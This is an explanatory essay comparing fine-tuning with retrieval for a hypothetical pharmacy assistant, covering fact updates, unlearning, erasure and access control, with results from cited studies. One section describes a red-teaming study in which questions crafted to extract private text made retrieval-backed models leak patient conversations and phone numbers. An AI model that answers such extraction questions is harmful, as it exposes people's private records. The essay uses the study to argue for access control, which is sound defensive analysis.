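The pharmacy's AI assistant has to refuse to explain forgery, give the current limit for pelmirol, and keep one customer's prescriptions from another. If a customer leaves and asks the pharmacy to erase their records, the pharmacy must also be able to remove those records from the texts the assistant uses. Experiments that compare fine-tuning with retrieval mostly test how well each method supplies facts, such as the pelmirol limit. Their results are little help in deciding which method is better for controlling behaviour, such as refusing to explain forgery, or for withdrawing a text.

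Fine-tuning is the natural choice for changing a model's behaviour. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues point out in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) that reinforcement learning and training on example answers improve how a model responds without necessarily teaching it anything new. *T-RAG* (2024), which describes a system that combines both methods, similarly says that fine-tuning can match an organisation's tone, while retrieval suits facts that change often.

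### Supplying a fact

Ovadia and colleagues tested models on events that happened after the models' training data ended. They had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023. They either continued the models' training on this text or retrieved passages from it for each question. For some of the fine-tuned models, they added ten paraphrases of each passage to the training text. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

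| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning with paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Plain fine-tuning helped two models slightly and left Llama 2 below chance. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, which suggests that a model can memorise a sentence without learning the fact in it. The test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 had written every question from a passage in the store. Retrieval's lead over fine-tuning was smaller on five academic subjects that were probably covered in the models' pretraining. Mistral's accuracy in anatomy was 55.6% with neither method, 57.0% after fine-tuning and 68.1% with retrieval. The paper describes retrieval as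 consistently better than fine-tuning on these subjects, and retrieval was ahead in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Fine-tuning did better in a study of agriculture. Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024), in *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, found that it raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points and that retrieval added another 5. They trained on questions and answers generated from documents, which may work better than raw text. The models may also have known a good deal about farming already. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), fine-tuning increased the share of expected facts that appeared in the answers by 22 to 25 points, but for GPT-4o Mini, precision fell by 11 points, so more of what it wrote was wrong or unsupported. The paper suggests that part of the gain may have come from bringing out knowledge already in the weights. Bringing out existing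 knowledge would not help with the new pelmirol limit.

Replacing an old fact seems harder than adding a new one. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested commercial fine-tuning services from OpenAI and Google with questions that differed from the training examples. On average, the fine-tuned models answered 37% of questions correctly when the information was new, but only 19% when it updated information from their earlier training, such as a medical guideline.

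#### Rare facts and imperfect retrievers

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, compared the methods on simple questions about obscure people and things, such as the city where someone was born. They tested twelve models with 80 million to 11 billion weights. For fine-tuning, a language model wrote questions and answers from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. For retrieval, they used either an ideal retriever, which always returned the right summary, or a real one. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models on one dataset, PopQA:

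| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Ideal retriever | Ideal retriever, fine-tuned | Real retriever | Real retriever, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2, 1.6 billion | 17.0% | 21.8% | 76.1% | 82.1% | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.5% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 81.5% | 61.5% | 62.1% |

The real retriever ranked the right summary first for only 59.4% of the questions, and the models saw only the top result. Retrieval still beat fine-tuning by about 30 points or more. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval helped the smallest of these three models most, and it then matched a model five times its size.

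The results depended heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. The models in the table used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged. When Soudani and colleagues instead updated all of StableLM2's weights using the same training data, its accuracy with the ideal retriever fell from 76.1% to 32.5%, but its accuracy without documents was higher than the low-rank version's. Updating all the weights had made the model rely more on what it had memorized and less on the documents it was given.

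#### Learning from the context and from training

Another advantage of retrieval is that models seem to reason more flexibly about facts in their context than about facts they learned in fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and descriptions of invented celebrities. For half of the celebrities, the training text always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and asked for the name.

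With all the descriptions in its context, the model's accuracy was almost perfect. After ordinary fine-tuning on them, its accuracy was near zero, well below chance. It always chose a celebrity from the other half, whose names had sometimes followed their descriptions in training. A model that has learned "The maximum daily dose of pelmirol is 30 mg" might similarly fail when a customer asks which of their medicines has a limit of 30 mg.

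Better training data closed most of this gap. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse the sentences and write out conclusions that followed from combining several documents. After fine-tuning on this larger set, the model was nearly as accurate on the celebrity test as it was with the text in its context, and it did better on some other tests. Some inferences remained hard with either method, especially those about a category that the training text mentioned only once. The experiment also supplied the text directly instead of using a retriever, so it doesn't measure how often a real system would find the right text.

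#### Cost

A developer might still prefer fine-tuning because retrieved passages make every question longer. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) lists what drives the cost of each method. For retrieval, this includes the number and length of the passages and the price of each search. For fine-tuning, it includes the number of training questions and the price per training token. Ignoring the search itself, if fine-tuning costs $F$ and each question would otherwise need $K$ passages of $L$ tokens at a price of $c$ per token, fine-tuning pays for itself after

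$$N = \frac{F}{K L c}$$

questions. With made-up but plausible figures of $500 for fine-tuning, five passages of 300 tokens, and $0.50 per million tokens, that is about 667,000 questions. If the pharmacy had to retrain every month to keep up with new limits, it would need that many questions a month. Fine-tuning is more attractive when the facts seldom change or the assistant has to work without a reliable connection, two of the conditions under which the 2026 agricultural study recommends it. The study prefers retrieval for large or frequently updated collections and when users need to know where an answer came from.

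### Withdrawing a text

When a customer asks the pharmacy to erase a record $z$, the pharmacy can delete it from the document store $D$. If $R(x, D)$ stands for the passages that the retriever returns for a question $x$, the assistant then answers from

$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x, R(x, D \setminus \{z\})\big)$$

This is exactly the distribution the model would have had if the record had never been in the store, provided that nobody trained the weights θ on the record. Removing the record's influence from the weights just as exactly would mean retraining the model from scratch without it. Unlearning methods try to approximate the result of that retraining by adjusting the existing weights.

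Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, designed a system to use this difference. They trained a small model only on text with few legal restrictions, such as old books and openly licensed code, and put copyrighted and private text in a store. Deleting a text from the store guarantees that it no longer contributes to any prediction. The researchers note that methods for removing a training example from the weights do not guarantee this and are hard to scale.

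Keeping so much text out of training made the model worse, but the store largely made up for it. Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. On eight kinds of text, most of them unlike its training data, the model averaged 19.0 without the store. Pythia, a similar-sized model trained on far more restricted text, averaged 11.3. Adding a store with the nearest-neighbour method lowered the model's average to 12.0, and on clinical notes the system scored 6.6, compared with 13.1 for Pythia. Putting retrieved text in the context, as the pharmacy does, lowered the average only to 16.9. However, the models had about 1.3 billion weights, and current models are much better at using their context, so this method would probably work better for the pharmacy than it did in these tests.

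Attempts to make models unlearn facts have often left those facts in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning methods to sets of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and tested them on the others, which could not be inferred from the ones used in retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Storing a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, can also bring facts back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), doing so raised the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that remained from 21% to 83% for unlearning methods that also tried to preserve a model's other abilities.

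These results don't rule out better unlearning, but the pharmacy can avoid depending on it by never training on customers' records. A deleted record may still survive in backups, conversation logs, saved answers or another document that quotes it, and the pharmacy has to find and delete each copy.

### Controlling who can fetch a record

The pharmacy usually wants to keep the neighbour's prescriptions but show them only to the neighbour. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a system without access control can leak the text in its store. They built one store from 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients and another from 500,000 company emails, and wrote questions designed to fetch private text and get the model to repeat it.

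With the medical store, 250 questions about particular diseases led GPT-3.5-turbo to reveal 148 matching conversations. With the emails, questions aimed at personal details extracted 205 items, such as phone numbers, from GPT-3.5-turbo and 256 from Llama-2-13B-Chat. These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more of these questions, but they still can't verify who is asking.

Zeng and colleagues also tried three changes to the retrieval, none of which depends on who is asking. Reranking had almost no effect. Summarising the retrieved passages roughly halved the leaks from untargeted questions, but slightly increased the number of personal details leaked from the emails in targeted attacks, since a good summary keeps the details relevant to the question. Returning only very close matches reduced leaks but made the system less useful.

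Access control does. The pharmacy labels each record with its owner, and the software passes the customer's identity $u$ from the login to the retriever. The retriever searches only $D_u$, the documents this customer may read:

$$R(x, D_u), \qquad D_u \subseteq D$$

The model then cannot repeat the neighbour's record, however the question is worded, because the record never enters the context. The software should apply the filter before it ranks the passages. If it took the top five first and then removed forbidden ones, other people's records could crowd out the customer's own. The search tool also has to run with the customer's permissions, not the pharmacy's. Even then, a wrong label on a record would still expose it.

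Fine-tuning can't provide this kind of control, because everyone who uses a model gets the same weights. If the pharmacy trained its assistant on prescriptions, it would have to rely on the model to decide when to reveal them. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-Neo, a small model whose pretraining data included the same company emails, revealed 245 email addresses from them in response to 5,000 questions. The researchers then repeated the questions with other text in the context:

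| Text in the context | Addresses from training | Phone numbers from training | Addresses from the store | Phone numbers from the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | | |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | | |
| Medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A different set of emails | 4 | 17 | 20 | 65 |

Retrieved text largely displaced what the model had memorised, but when that text was private, the model leaked it instead. Retrieval suppressed the memorised addresses without removing them from the weights, and the same model revealed them when it had no documents. Retrieval from a public store may therefore give private training data some extra protection, but only access control protects the store.

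### Training a model to use its documents

Fine-tuning made retrieval less accurate in the current-events test by Ovadia and colleagues, and much less accurate when Soudani and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights. In both cases, the training examples contained no retrieved documents. Several methods combine fine-tuning and retrieval more successfully by including documents in the training examples.

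Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) describe one of them in *RAFT*. For the pharmacy, it would work like this:

1. Take a leaflet and have a strong language model write a question that it answers, such as "What is the maximum daily dose of pelmirol?"
2. Put the leaflet in the context together with several distractors, such as leaflets for similar drugs.
3. In some of the examples, leave the right leaflet out and keep only distractors.
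4. Have the strong model write an answer that quotes the relevant sentence, reasons from it and then gives the dose.
5. Fine-tune the assistant's model on these answers, with the question and the documents in the context.

If $z^*$ is the right leaflet, $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the distractors and $a$ is the written answer, the loss for an example with the right leaflet is

$$-\log p_\theta(a \mid x, z^*, z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

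This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model lowers its loss by finding the useful passage and ignoring the others, which it must also do with real search results.

Zhang, Patil and colleagues compared RAFT with fine-tuning the same Llama 2 model on questions and answers without documents. On questions about software from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the model trained without documents got 61.1% right from memory but only 42.6% with retrieved documents, while RAFT got 74.0%. On HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from two articles, RAFT got 35.3%, compared with 4.4% for the other model with retrieval. Part of that gain probably came from learning the expected style of answer. On yes-or-no medical questions, RAFT did only slightly better, with 73.3% compared with 71.6%.

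Step 3 would be a problem for the pharmacy because RAFT keeps the correct answer even when the right leaflet is missing, which teaches the model to answer from memory. That may help with facts that don't change, but it would be dangerous for doses. For those examples, the pharmacy should instead write answers such as "These leaflets don't give a children's dose", so that the model learns to abstain when the leaflets don't contain the answer.

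Trust-Align does this with direct preference optimisation. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) built about 19,000 pairs of good and bad answers. The good answers cite the documents for their claims, or decline to answer if the documents don't contain the answer. The bad ones have faults such as unsupported claims, wrong citations or needless refusals to answer. They scored models on a combination of correct answers, appropriate refusals and good citations. After this training, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 12.6, 36.0 and 17.7 points higher on three datasets than it did after an earlier method for training models to cite. The score measures what the training rewarded, so the gains may be smaller for other faults. As with Longpre's training, the model could still repeat a misprint in a document.

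In *Self-RAG* (2023), Asai, Wu and colleagues trained a model to decide when to fetch documents and to criticise its own draft. A separate model added markers to about 150,000 training examples, recording whether the answer needed a search, whether each passage was relevant, whether it supported the answer, and how useful the answer was. After fine-tuning on these examples, the main model writes the markers itself. The system can draft a continuation from each of several passages and keep the one that scores best on the markers. On PopQA questions about rare facts, the version with 7 billion weights got 54.9% right. A model trained on the same instructions without markers or passages, and then given retrieved documents, got 48.7%. For questions about doses, the pharmacy should still force a search every time.

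All three methods teach a model to use documents well, but not to refuse harmful requests when documents are present. To teach that, the pharmacy would need to add examples like those Zhan and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, which combined harmful requests with access to a search tool.

Some of the benefit may be available without training. Soudani and colleagues used software to pick out the most relevant retrieved sentence or document and repeat it at the start of the context. They report that this beat every combination of fine-tuning and ordinary retrieval they tried.

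### Who can still fine-tune

Retrieval works with any model that accepts text, but fine-tuning requires either the weights or the provider's permission. OpenAI has been withdrawing that permission. According to its published timeline, OpenAI ended access on May 7, 2026 for organisations that had never used its self-serve fine-tuning, and on July 2 it stopped new training for customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

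Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, so a version trained on the last possible day would normally work for about a week. OpenAI may offer some customers dedicated capacity beyond that date.

In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, Sawers (2026) reports that the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This is a good reason to stop fine-tuning models to write in a certain format. It is a less convincing reason to stop training them to resist distractors or abstain, because OpenAI's own experience with sycophancy suggested that prompts affect such behaviour less than training does. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools,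 argued that a few specialised companies are training models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May that companies could fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o models running until March 31, 2027, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after training on them ends. According to its documentation, Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5, and automatically pauses a job once it has cost $5,000. A pharmacy that depends on any of these services could face the same kind of deadline again.

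Open-weight models avoid that risk, because developers can keep training and running them once they have downloaded the weights. Thinking Machines released the weights of a model called Inkling in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes customisation as the company's current focus. Developers can fine-tune Inkling on Tinker, a service that runs the training infrastructure for them (The Decoder, *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*). According to IBM, Inkling has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion at a time. Storing all of them at two bytes each takes nearly 2 terabytes of memory, so a pharmacy would probably rent access to the model. A smaller model is more practical to run in-house, such as Ministral 3B from Microsoft's list of open models for fine-tuning, whose 3 billion weights would take about 6 gigabytes.

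If the pharmacy uses its own model, it also has to do tests that a provider would otherwise do. It has to check that fine-tuning has not weakened the model's refusals, then repeat the tests with leaflets in the context. If it can't do that, it would be safer to use a well-tested commercial model without further training and focus on the document store.

### The pharmacy's three requests

The table shows what the pharmacy could reasonably ask of each method.

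| Request | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the maximum daily dose of pelmirol?" | Train the model to follow the leaflet in its context and to abstain if the dose is missing. Don't rely on training to teach the figure. | Fetch the current leaflet for every question about a dose. Replace the leaflet when the limit changes. |
| "How do I forge a prescription?" | Train the model to refuse, using examples with and without documents. The knowledge will probably stay in the weights. | Don't expect leaflets to prevent a harmful answer, and test whether they make one more likely. A store of rules or labelled requests can support a separate filter. |
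| "Which prescriptions has my neighbour collected?" | Keep customers' records out of the training data. | Search only the records that the logged-in customer may read. Delete a record and its copies when its owner asks for erasure. |
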